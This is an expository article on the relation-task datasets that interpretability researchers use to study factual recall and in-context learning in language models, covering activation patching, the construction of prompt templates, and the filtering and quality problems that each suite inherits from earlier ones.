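# Relation-task suites for studying in-context learning and factual recall in language models

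## What is a relation task?

A relation task is a small test in which a language model receives one word of a pair and has to produce the other. Every pair in the test has the same relation. If the relation is country to capital, for example, the model receives France and has to produce Paris. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, build many of their experiments on lists of such pairs.

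A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes which words are likely to come next. France and Paris can go into a prompt in several ways:

- as a statement to finish: "The capital of France is"
- as a list of solved pairs with the last one open: "Japan: Tokyo, Italy: Rome, Kenya: Nairobi, France:"
- as a question: "What is the capital of France?"

The correct answer to each prompt is Paris, which none of the prompts contains. The model can only get it from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Researchers call this factual recall. The statement and the question name the relation with the word "capital", but the list doesn't, so the model has to work out from Tokyo, Rome and Nairobi that the pairs concern capitals before recalling the same fact about France.

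### Subjects, objects and templates

A relation (capital) links a subject (France) to an object (Paris), and the three together make a fact, or triple, written (France, capital, Paris). One can also treat the relation as a function r, with r(France) = Paris and r(Japan) = Tokyo. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) gathered pairs for 47 relations, including musicians and their instruments, fruits and their colours, and adjectives and their antonyms.

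A template is a sentence frame with a slot for the subject, such as "The capital of [subject] is", which researchers reuse for every subject. One relation can have several templates. Hernandez and colleagues compared four for capitals, including "What is the capital of [subject]? It is the city of". The prompt format is the overall arrangement of the prompt, whether a statement, a question, multiple choice or a list of examples. The distinction between template and format is a little blurred, since the last template above starts as a question and ends as an unfinished statement.

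The odd ending is there because a model may well answer a bare question with a whole sentence, and then its first word is "The" rather than the capital. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, dealt with this by putting one solved example before each question so that the models would return only the capital. A solved subject-object pair placed before the query is called a demonstration. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt has several.

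### Stated and inferred relations

A few-shot prompt can still state its relation. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues put two complete sentences, about LeBron James and basketball and about Roger Federer and tennis, before "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In another version, they deleted the relation words, leaving only the two name-sport pairs followed by Messi's name, so the model had to infer the relation.

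*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) breaks the inferred case into two steps. Its example pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then leaves Marie Curie's country blank. The model must first find a relation r that maps Einstein to Germany and Newton to England, here nationality, and then compute r(Curie). Both steps require stored facts. Without a stored link between Einstein and Germany, for example, the model could not use that pair to recognise nationality.

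The demonstrations must also be enough to single out one relation. Huang and colleagues assume that any two pairs fit at most one relation, but real lists often break this assumption. In the list of capitals above, Tokyo, Rome and Nairobi are also the largest cities in their countries, and so is Paris. A model that had inferred "largest city" would therefore score full marks. Adding Australia and Canberra to the demonstrations would separate the two relations.

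In-context learning is doing a task from information or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. To complete an unlabelled list of countries and capitals, a model therefore needs in-context learning to infer the relation and factual recall to supply the object. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, call this combination contextual recall, and they built an artificial case in which a model has one ability without the other. They trained a very small model on synthetic text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. A run of filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute, and the statistics of those tokens indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned to supply the right attribute after the filler, but its accuracy was close to zero on bare lists of subjects and attributes.

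Further training on lists made from half of the subjects then fixed the problem for the other half as well. The most natural explanation, which Vasudeva and colleagues propose, is that the model had already stored the facts but could not infer which of them the list called for. It is doubtful how far this carries over to ordinary models, because their model had only two layers and its initial training included no lists, while ordinary training text presumably contains many.

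If the prompt contains an answer, the model can copy it, so a correct output is not evidence of recall. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) examines prompts in which a false capital, such as London for Poland, competes with the memorised one. It reports that models lean more towards the memorised answer as the country and the false city become more frequent.

### The model in outline

The language models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and each model splits text in its own way. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). "The capital of France is" would typically be split into five tokens, one per word, and so have five token positions.

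For each token in the prompt, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states for a prompt form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 2,560 numbers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*).

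A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds two things to it. In the notation of Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, lightly simplified, the update at position i in layer ℓ is

new state(i) = old state(i) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The term a comes from attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, then brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The term m comes from the feed-forward layer (often called the MLP), which transforms the state at each position separately, after a has been added. Only attention heads move information between positions, and they move it only forwards in the text.

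After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities, called the output distribution over next tokens. For the prompt about France, the relevant distribution is the one at the final word, "is". To produce a longer answer, the model appends a token to the text and runs again.

The word France enters at the fourth position and the model predicts Paris at the fifth, so some attention head, at some layer, must carry information from one position to the other. That information could be the identity of the country, the name of the capital already worked out, or something in between. We can't tell which from the output alone.

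### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard experiment for such questions. It replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. Swapping France for Italy takes three runs.

1. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the hidden state at the position of Italy after, say, layer 10.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is" with no interference, and check that it predicts Paris.
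3. Run the France prompt again. After layer 10, overwrite the hidden state at the position of France with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the prediction changes to Rome, the saved state held enough information about the country to determine the answer from that point on. If the prediction stays at Paris, the information needed for the answer had already reached the final position in the first ten layers. The experimenter then repeats the third run for each of the other layers.

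Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this swap on 194 countries and their capitals, using three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B). When they replaced the state for Italy with the state for France in the question about Italy's capital, the models output Paris, except in roughly the top third of the layers, where the swap had no effect and the output was Rome. The newer Gemma model behaves similarly. Zahedi and colleagues took a list of five solved pairs followed by Russia and copied in the state for Japan. The model output Tokyo for swaps up to layer 21 and Moscow from layer 22. Across their country-capital pairs, the copied state produced the new capital 99% of the time, and it also worked for 80% of antonym pairs. These rates are favourable because the team kept only single-token words and items that the model already got right.

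The layer at which the swap stops working is the interesting part of such a result, because a swap before the first layer is guaranteed to work. Replacing the state for France there is the same as typing Italy into the prompt. Replacing it at every layer at once is equally uninformative, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the proof, which a reviewer had pointed out. Before the first layer, the final word "is" has the same vector in both prompts. In each layer, attention at that position then draws on exactly the vectors it would have had in the Italy run, so the state there matches the Italy run all the way to the output. This argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even for a transformer with random weights.

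The strength of the conclusion also depends on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish a clean run, which shows the behaviour under study, from a corrupted run, which does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, corrupting either one leaves the behaviour intact, so each looks dispensable although the model needs at least one of them.

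Patching also gives information only about what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds those that select which attribute to recall, and patching in an Italian version of the sentence finds those that track the language. Similarly, the France and Italy swap cannot show how the model represents "capital", because both prompts contain that word.

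### Why researchers use these tasks

This method needs pairs of prompts that differ in one known respect. Relation tasks make these easy to produce, since any other country can replace France in the template. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) picks replacement countries at random and measures how much each patch changes the score of the correct capital. Hochman and colleagues are stricter and require the substitute to be the same kind of thing as the original subject and to take up the same number of tokens in the same positions, as when Bill Gates replaces Angela Merkel in a sentence about mother tongues. Researchers can instead add random noise to the original subject, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends substitution because the altered prompt is still an ordinary one that the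 model can handle.

The answers are short as well, often a single token, so an experimenter can measure success from the output distribution without having to grade prose. The correct answers are known in advance. Many items share the same form, so an experimenter can tell a regularity from an accident of one prompt. The experimenter can also vary the subject, the relation or the format while keeping the other two fixed, for example by changing France to Italy, capital to currency, or a statement to a list.

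Experiments that skip the last of these variations are the most likely to mislead, because the main danger with relation tasks is that an effect may come from the prompt rather than the relation.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how much measured recall can depend on the prompt template. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards the model produced the right capital for 99.5% of the tested facts when the prompt was "The capital of X is", and for none of them when it was "- Capital of X:". Testing only the second template would have missed everything the model had learned. When they took the hidden state just before the answer in the first kind of prompt and patched it into the second, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The reverse patch lowered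 accuracy on the first kind of prompt to 2.3%.

These were small models that had learned the facts through artificial training, and the size of the gap varies. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, reached 60% on the list form without a patch.

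## Which suites are in use, and where do their pairs come from?

Much of the research on factual recall draws on one family of lists. The facts come from Wikidata, the free structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They were collected in LAMA, ParaRel and CounterFact, and then reused in the suites that interpretability researchers built in 2023. Each team adapted the lists to its own question and kept many of its predecessors' choices. Lists of word relations, such as antonyms and plurals, date back further, to tests of word analogies.

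### Word analogies

Mikolov and colleagues popularised these tests in 2013 as a way of examining word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. An analogy question supplies one complete pair and half of another: France is to Paris as Japan is to what? The solver computes

vector(Paris) − vector(France) + vector(Japan)

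and looks for the word whose vector lies nearest to the result. If it finds Tokyo, the step from country to capital has about the same length and direction in both cases, so the four words form a parallelogram.

Early test sets covered relations unevenly. *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) discusses a large set in which roughly half of the questions count as "semantic", and most of those involve proper names. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published a more balanced set, BATS, in 2016. It has 50 pairs for each of 40 relations, divided equally among inflection, word formation, word meaning and encyclopaedic facts.

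The scoring drew heavier criticism than the coverage. When the solver looks for the nearest word, it normally ignores the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, argued that heuristics of this kind make it doubtful whether a correct answer reveals anything about the geometry. In the question "dog is to dogs as car is to what?", the vectors for dog and dogs lie close together, so their difference is small and the computed point lies close to car. The nearest word may well be car itself. Once the solver ignores car, the next candidate is probably cars, which it would have found without using the difference. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) made the related complaint that success depended heavily on how close the answer lay to the words in the question.

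Other objections concern the parallelogram itself. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared it with people's judgements of relational similarity and found that it captured some relations better than others. A short proof in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that it cannot hold for antonyms. If one vector v led from every word to its opposite, then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0 and big and small would have the same vector. An analogy solver could still score well on antonyms, because with v near zero and the question word excluded, it would return that word's nearest neighbour, which may be its antonym.

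Language models produce the missing word themselves, so they don't need such a solver. Researchers still use the fixed difference as a simple baseline. Hernandez and colleagues, for instance, tried replacing the model's own computation with one constant vector added to the subject's hidden state, and found that this worked less well than the affine map they proposed.

### LAMA, ParaRel and CounterFact

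LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis, is the starting point for most of the factual lists. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, wanted to know how much factual knowledge a language model holds compared with a database that a program has extracted from text. They took their facts from four places:

- T-REx, a collection that matches Wikidata triples to sentences in Wikipedia, supplied 34,039 facts across 41 relations.
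- Google-RE, a set of facts that people had extracted from Wikipedia by hand, supplied 5,527 birthplaces, birth dates and places of death.
- ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, supplied 11,458 items across 16 relations, such as "Ravens can fly".
- SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, supplied 305 questions, which the team rewrote as statements.

The strongest model in their comparison was BERT, a transformer that can fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. They wrote one template by hand for each Wikidata and Google-RE relation, with a blank for the object. They accepted only single-token objects and limited every model's predictions to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. They dropped two of the five Google-RE relations because most of the objects in those relations were longer than one token. They also capped each T-REx relation at 1,000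 facts. Because a different template sometimes worked better, they described their scores as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel to test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes, which requires more than one template per relation. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should both lead to Showtime. They began with LAMA's templates, added the correct ones from an automatically generated collection of paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote others themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample of the templates agreed that they were paraphrases 95.5% of the time.

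They also dropped three of LAMA's 41 relations for being poorly defined or mixing different kinds of entity. They removed entries such as "sitcom" and "thriller" from the genre relation because most of its items concerned music and the new templates would not fit the others. After they removed every object that was not a single token in all the models they tested, 26,813 subject-object pairs remained.

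For ParaTrex, a later extension, *UniArk* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write the paraphrases. It gave the model each relation's LAMA template and Wikidata description, asked for some templates of at most seven words and some of more than fifteen, and obtained 1,526 templates for 40 relations.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact to test edits to single facts in a model's weights. The team needed to distinguish a real change of fact from a model merely repeating a new word. They objected that existing tests often asked for edits the model already considered likely, and that the first set they had used checked for side effects on randomly chosen facts. Random facts are a weak check because an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location is more likely to damage what the model knows about the Louvre than about an unrelated subject.

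Each CounterFact record starts with a triple from ParaRel and adds a false object, drawn from the objects of the same relation. *AKEW* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone 5, whose true producer is Apple and whose false one is Iveco, a lorry maker. The record has one prompt for making the edit, two paraphrases to test whether the edit carries over to other wordings, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true object. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The record also has prompts that call for longer text. CounterFact has 21,919 records with 20,391 subjects, and an average of 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations.

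CounterFact came to be used in studies of mechanisms because researchers with no interest in editing can ignore its false objects and use the rest as a ready-made list of facts with prompts.

### The LRE suite

Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a model gets from subject to object by an affine map, the linear relational embedding (LRE), and whether it does so for only some kinds of relation. They couldn't answer the second question with CounterFact, because all its subjects and objects are Wikidata entities. They added word relations, everyday knowledge and social stereotypes, which brought their suite to 47 relations and 11,089 pairs.

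The 26 factual relations contain 9,696 of these pairs, spread very unevenly. The two longest lists, the mothers of 994 people and the fathers of 991, make up a fifth of the factual pairs, and the ten longest make up 84%. Native languages, occupations, athletes' positions, and the countries and continents of landmarks have between 800 and 1,000 pairs each. Countries and their capitals have only 24 pairs, as do countries and their languages, and two lists about presidents have 19 each. An average over relations therefore gives 24 capitals the same weight as 994 mothers, while an average over pairs would mostly reflect people, landmarks and companies.

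The short lists also make the measurements coarse. Each trial uses eight of the 24 capitals as demonstrations and the other 16 for testing, so a single country accounts for more than six percentage points of the trial's score. Hernandez and colleagues ran 24 trials with different demonstrations, but every trial drew on the same 24 countries.

The 8 commonsense relations have 374 pairs and include the tool for a task, the inside and outside colours of a fruit, and whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The 6 linguistic relations have 806 pairs, but 482 of these just match a word to its first or last letter. The rest are antonyms, past tenses, comparatives and superlatives.

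The remaining 7 relations, with 213 pairs, concern bias, and their labels are stereotypes. For example, one item pairs "doctor" with "man". A model that scores highly on these relations has reproduced common prejudices about names, occupations and university subjects, so pooling the result with factual accuracy would be misleading.

According to the paper, six of the factual relations come from Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, and the team compiled the other three groups itself. But the factual lists include Pokémon and their evolutions, superheroes and their archenemies, presidents' years of birth and election, company chief executives, and people's mothers and fathers. These alone are more than six relations that look out of place in CounterFact, which descends from LAMA, so the origin of some lists is uncertain.

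Experiments also use fewer pairs than the published size suggests. Hernandez and colleagues applied a known-fact filter, which keeps only the pairs that the model under study already answers correctly. For their main model, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model from 2021, 4,652 of the 9,696 factual pairs passed the filter.

### The two suites for in-context learning

Todd and colleagues looked for function vectors, which carry the demonstrated task inside the model. To argue that these vectors are general, they assembled more than 40 tasks of many kinds, including some that don't depend on stored facts. In some tasks, as in most relation tasks, the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt. In others, it has to pick a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list of animals or the only person named in a sentence.

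The pairs come from several sources. Published word lists supplied 2,398 antonym pairs, 2,881 synonym pairs, and between 4,705 and 5,200 translations from English into each of French, German and Spanish. Five lists came from the LRE suite, and they pair landmarks with countries, musicians with instruments, people with occupations, athletes with sports, and products with companies. The list of American national parks and their states came from Wikipedia.

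ChatGPT wrote several of the others. The team asked it for a list of countries and then for their capitals, which produced 197 pairs, eight times as many as in the LRE suite. The team checked the answers for parks around the world by hand, because ChatGPT tended to invent parks, and also corrected the past tenses of verbs. The paper describes no such check for the capitals or the currencies. The capitals are probably more accurate than the currencies, since a country's capital is among the most frequently stated facts about it, but the capitals list is also one of the six tasks used for the main results.

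The antonym and translation lists originally had several answers for some words. For example, "simple" had both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites. Todd and colleagues had GPT-4 choose one answer for each of these words, then checked the choices by hand. Having a single answer makes scoring easy, but GPT-4's choices helped determine which answers count as correct for other models.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, pursued a similar idea with a smaller suite of 18 tasks, all with single-token answers. Six are operations on letters, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, and a program generated their items. Four are translation tasks, which the team made by translating a language's most frequent words with a software package. Four are grammatical or lexical, from public lists on GitHub. The last four are factual, taken from CounterFact: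 the capital of a country, the native language of a person, the continent of a place, and the religion associated with a place or person.

The published description of these tasks contains copying errors. It includes "English to Spanish" twice, the second time for a task that translates into French, and describes the location-to-continent task as naming a person's native language. These errors don't necessarily affect the data, but anyone reusing the suite should check the actual lists of pairs.

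| Suite | Where the pairs come from | Size | Example | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (2019) | Wikidata, Google-RE, ConceptNet, SQuAD | 51,329 facts and questions | Adolphe Adam, died in, Paris | Measure the knowledge in a model |
| ParaRel (2021) | T-REx, with LAMA's relations | 38 relations, 26,813 pairs, 328 templates | Homeland, originally aired on, Showtime | Compare answers across wordings |
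| CounterFact (2022) | ParaRel, with neighbours from Wikidata | 21,919 records | iPhone 5, produced by, Apple | Test edits to single facts |
| LRE suite (2023) | CounterFact, Wikidata, the team's own lists | 47 relations, 11,089 pairs | Miles Davis, plays, trumpet | Test for affine maps |
| Function-vector suite (2023) | Word lists, ChatGPT, Wikipedia, LRE suite | Over 40 tasks | good, antonym, bad | Find vectors that carry a task |
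| Task-vector suite (2023) | Generated items, word lists, CounterFact | 18 tasks | France, capital, Paris | Separate learning a task from applying it |

### Sets made for one experiment

Some experiments need tighter control than any of these suites offers. For *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used a single relation, athletes and their sports, which suited their attempt to trace recall to individual neurons. Chughtai and colleagues used only 106 prompts over 10 relations. In ORION, a collection by Variengien and Winsor, every subject has a value for every relation in its set, so an experimenter can change either the subject or the relation and keep the other fixed. In the older suites, changing the relation usually means changing the subject too. For example, a musician in the LRE suite has an instrument but no capital.

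Invented facts, like those of Jang and colleagues and of Vasudeva and colleagues, give the experimenter even more control. The experimenter decides how often the capital of an invented country appears in the training data and in what wording, whereas nobody knows either exactly for the capital of France in an ordinary model's training data.

### What one suite passes to the next

The real-world lists remain in use. *REACT* (2025), a study of knowledge editing, uses the 21,919 records of CounterFact, split into 10,000 for training, 1,919 for validation and 10,000 for testing. *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (2024) added 27,737 records in the same style, built from ParaRel pairs that another team had already processed. GPT-4 identified the parts of each triple and wrote a further prompt, and the results were checked by hand.

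Suites that reuse facts from earlier datasets also inherit their selection rules. When Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, they removed objects that took more than one token in BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, three related models from 2018 and 2019. This excluded long or rare names for reasons unrelated to the models that researchers study now. CounterFact took its triples from ParaRel, and both the LRE suite and the task-vector suite took facts from CounterFact. The filter is probably one reason CounterFact has only 749 different objects for its 20,391 subjects, an average of 27 subjects per object.

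Reuse can also add a filter. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) adapted ParaRel to study what a model does when the prompt contradicts its memory. Many of ParaRel's templates put the object in the middle of the sentence, which suits models that fill in blanks, but most current models can only continue a text. The study therefore kept only the templates that end with the object. It then kept only the triples for which GPT2-XL, an open model from 2019, ranked the true object first, and paired them with false objects to which GPT2-XL assigned especially low probability. The resulting set has 21,308 false triples. This filtering is sensible for an experiment on GPT2-XL, but anyone who applies the set to another model inherits a selection based on GPT2-XL's predictions.

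Shared source data also affects how much weight a replication deserves. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used both CounterFact and the LRE suite to study Mamba, a language model without attention heads. If most of the factual relations in the LRE suite come from CounterFact, results on the two are not independent, and a quirk in the original records could appear in both. The function-vector and task-vector suites overlap in the same way through the LRE suite and CounterFact, although their word lists come from different sources.

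### Wrong, ambiguous and outdated answers

Most of these lists have one accepted answer per prompt, even when several are correct. In the LAMA examples that Petroni and colleagues printed, the accepted answer to "Sodium sulfide consists of" is "sodium", although "sulfur" is just as good. For "You would celebrate because you are", the accepted answer is "alive", and BERT's first choice was "happy". BERT's answer "Labour" for the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, also counted as an error because the accepted spelling was "Labor".

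Petroni and colleagues partly allowed for multiple answers. If their data gave several objects for the same subject and relation, they removed the others from the ranking before scoring the one under test. This works only for alternatives that are in the data. For everyday knowledge, the accepted answer is the word from a particular source sentence, and other words would usually be correct too.

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) examined the ParaRel relations in which each subject should have exactly one object. They found duplicates, such as two identical entries stating that Audi produces the Audi R8. Wikidata has separate records for the racing car and the sports car, but the names alone do not distinguish them. They also found contradictions. The SNES-CD, a games console, appears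 once with Sony as its producer and once with Nintendo.

The official-language relation had the most duplicates, with 280 among its 900 entries. Many countries have more than one official language, so the relation did not belong in this group, and Hagström and colleagues removed it. In the other relations, they deleted every subject that occurred more than once. The total fell from 23,097 triples to 21,830. About 900 of the 1,267 deleted triples came from the official-language relation, so the remaining 30 relations lost fewer than 400 in total, or under 2%, and none of them lost more than a tenth of its entries.

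Some answers are different but compatible, and these remain after duplicates are deleted. The permitted birthplaces in ParaRel include both Glasgow and Scotland, and the fields of work include both biology and science. If a person's label is the narrower term and a model gives the broader one, its answer is true, but exact matching counts it as wrong. Hagström and colleagues identified such overlaps in 12 of the 30 relations they kept.

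Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from the original ParaRel, a year before the cleaned version came out. Some of the duplicates and conflicts may therefore have passed into CounterFact and from there into the later suites, though nobody appears to have counted them. Meng and colleagues point out an ambiguous record, which states, as a false fact for editing, that Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". In Wikidata the word refers to a kind of music, but the prompt doesn't indicate this, and after the edit the models wrote about landscapes and grazing livestock.

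Other labels were once correct but are now out of date. *AKEW*, which tests how well editing methods handle real changes, has an example that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British head of government and gives no end date. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the new answer is also out of date. The same can happen to the 298 chief executives in the LRE suite and to LAMA items such as Dani Alves's football club. Capitals, native languages and the instruments of dead musicians are much less likely to change.

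Outdated labels are easy to miss in an experiment that uses a known-fact filter. A model with recent training data may name a company's current chief executive when the list still gives a former one. The answer is scored as wrong, and the filter removes the pair. The experimenter sees only that the list is slightly shorter, not that the missing pairs are disproportionately facts that have changed.

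## How does a list of pairs become a set of test prompts?

To test a language model on the LRE suite's list of 24 countries and capitals, an experimenter has to word the prompts, choose which pairs to show as examples, decide which answers count as correct, and combine the result with those for other relations. Hernandez and colleagues did all this to test whether an affine map can substitute for the model's own computation. Their list of capitals is short enough to follow through every step.

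### Choosing a relation and cleaning its pairs

The simplest relations to test have exactly one correct object for each subject. Capitals come close, although South Africa has three. Parent and child is worse, because the list may include one child and the model may name another. The LRE suite has this problem with fruits, because it lists one outside colour for each. Hernandez and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their results, because they study only the object that the model predicts. But they also drop every pair on which the model's answer differs from the list, so they would drop an apple listed as red if the model answered green.

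In some relations, many subjects share the same object. The 24 countries have 24 different capitals, but the suite's 318 athletes share only five sports. If a patching experiment swaps one athlete for another at random, the correct answer will often stay the same, which makes the swap uninformative. Having few possible objects also makes the correct one easier to guess.

Cleaning removes pairs that the model could complete without using the relation being tested. Todd and colleagues deleted cognates from their translation lists, presumably because a model can get many of these right, or nearly right, by repeating the English word. Lists of capitals contain similar cases, such as Singapore and Mexico City. The team also kept only antonym and synonym pairs in which both words were single tokens, which makes scoring easy but favours short, common words.

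### Writing the template

The template has to end just before the object, because the model can use only the text before it to predict the object. That text also has to make the relation clear, which natural sentences often don't do by that point. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem with a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. One of their sentences calls a woman the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger and Krishna Shroff. They give the model the whole sentence with blanks for Jackie and Tiger, then ask for the completed text. The prompt therefore already names Krishna as the other child when the model has to produce Tiger's name. This allows varied, natural wording, but the prompts are harder to compare than 24 prompts that differ only in the name of the country.

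A template can end in the right place and still allow the wrong kind of word. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote CounterFact's prompts for this reason in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They found "plays as" too vague for an athlete's position and expanded it to "plays in the position of". "The capital of France is" is also vague, since "located" or "beautiful" could follow. If the experimenter accepts only "Paris", these sensible continuations count as failures of recall. The longer ending "is the city of" rules out most of them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, instead put "Fact:" at the start of each prompt, which slightly improved performance.

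Word order also affects what the hidden state at the subject can contain. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the hidden state at "France" can already reflect the relation. In "France has the capital city of", the state at "France" cannot depend on the later words, because attention only carries information forwards. Chughtai and colleagues put the subject first, which suits their aim of separating what the model gets from the subject and what it gets from the relation words.

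Solved examples weaken this separation because they reveal the relation before the final subject appears. To check whether their maps relied on this, Hernandez and colleagues estimated the maps from few-shot prompts, then applied them to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject, and got similar results.

### Drawing demonstrations and holding out queries

In each trial, Hernandez and colleagues drew eight pairs at random as demonstrations, which left sixteen for testing. With countries chosen for illustration, a full prompt in their layout is:

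```
The capital of Japan is Tokyo
The capital of Italy is Rome
The capital of Kenya is Nairobi
The capital of Canada is Ottawa
The capital of Egypt is Cairo
The capital of Peru is Lima
The capital of Spain is Madrid
The capital of Poland is Warsaw
The capital of France is
```

The other fifteen test prompts in the trial have the same first eight lines and a different country in the last line. After eight lines that each end in a capital, the model is much less likely to continue with "located".

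They used eight demonstrations because that was the most they could fit on their graphics card with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores levelled off at about five. Five demonstrations would have left 19 capitals for testing.

The team also used the eight pairs to estimate the affine map. For each pair, they built a prompt with the other seven as solved examples, followed by the pair's country as the open query. They then calculated how small changes in the subject's hidden state would change the state from which the model predicts the object. This gave a local affine approximation for each country. They averaged the eight approximations into one map and applied it to the remaining countries.

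The test countries have to be new. If the prompt already contained "The capital of France is Paris", the model could copy the answer. And if France had been used to determine the map, a correct answer for France would be weaker evidence that the map works for capitals in general.

A query's object can appear in the demonstrations even when its subject is held out. With eight athletes as demonstrations and only five sports, the query's sport will often appear already. This can't happen with the capitals, since all 24 are different.

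Testing a map on new countries also doesn't show whether it is specific to capitals, since it might produce a country's best-known city whatever the relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) address this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

### The known-fact filter

The known-fact filter removes every pair that the model gets wrong, because a study of recall needs facts that the model can recall. If GPT-J doesn't produce Lima as the capital of Peru, for example, an experimenter can't find out which hidden states that answer depends on.

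Hernandez and colleagues could have calculated their main score without the filter, because the score measures whether the map's answer matches the model's, not whether the answer is true. But if both gave the same wrong capital, the match would not be evidence about how the model retrieves facts.

For GPT-J, the filter left 5,474 of the 11,089 pairs, or 49%. The count excludes demonstrations, which matters for short lists. The published figure for capitals is 16 out of 24 because eight of the countries were demonstrations in each trial, and GPT-J answered the other 16 correctly every time. The table gives the average number of correct answers per trial for three models.

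| Relation | Pairs in the suite | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 24 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Company and chief executive | 298 | 15.4 | 90.2 | 155.5 |
| Person and occupation | 821 | 42.0 | 131.5 | 404.0 |
| Person and father | 991 | 109.2 | 206.1 | 675.5 |
| Person and mother | 994 | 83.5 | 182.8 | 613.5 |

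The filter changes the suite's composition as well as its size. Pairs about people's mothers and fathers make up 20% of the factual pairs before filtering, but only 8% of those that GPT-J gets right. Three other relations (people's native languages, and the countries and continents of landmarks) rise from 28% to 45%. So a result for "factual relations" in GPT-J is largely about landmarks and native languages.

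A similar selection probably happens within each relation. Language models learn rarely mentioned facts less reliably, so a company whose chief executive is often in the news is more likely to pass the filter than an obscure company. The size of this effect is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues estimated the popularity of subjects from a year of Wikipedia page views and found only a weak link between low popularity and errors. But page views are a rough substitute for how often a subject appears in the training text, and they tested only one model, Llama2-7B-chat. If models handle famous and obscure entities differently, the results of filtered experiments will mostly reflect how they handle the famous ones.

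The filter also makes models hard to compare. GPT-2 XL is tested on the mothers of about 84 people and LLaMA-13B on the mothers of about 614. If an affine map fits one model better, the reason may be the model or the people it was tested on. An experimenter can restrict both models to the pairs that both get right, but the weaker model then determines the selection, and most of the remaining people will probably be well known. Reporting results for both the shared pairs and each model's full set at least shows how much the selection matters.

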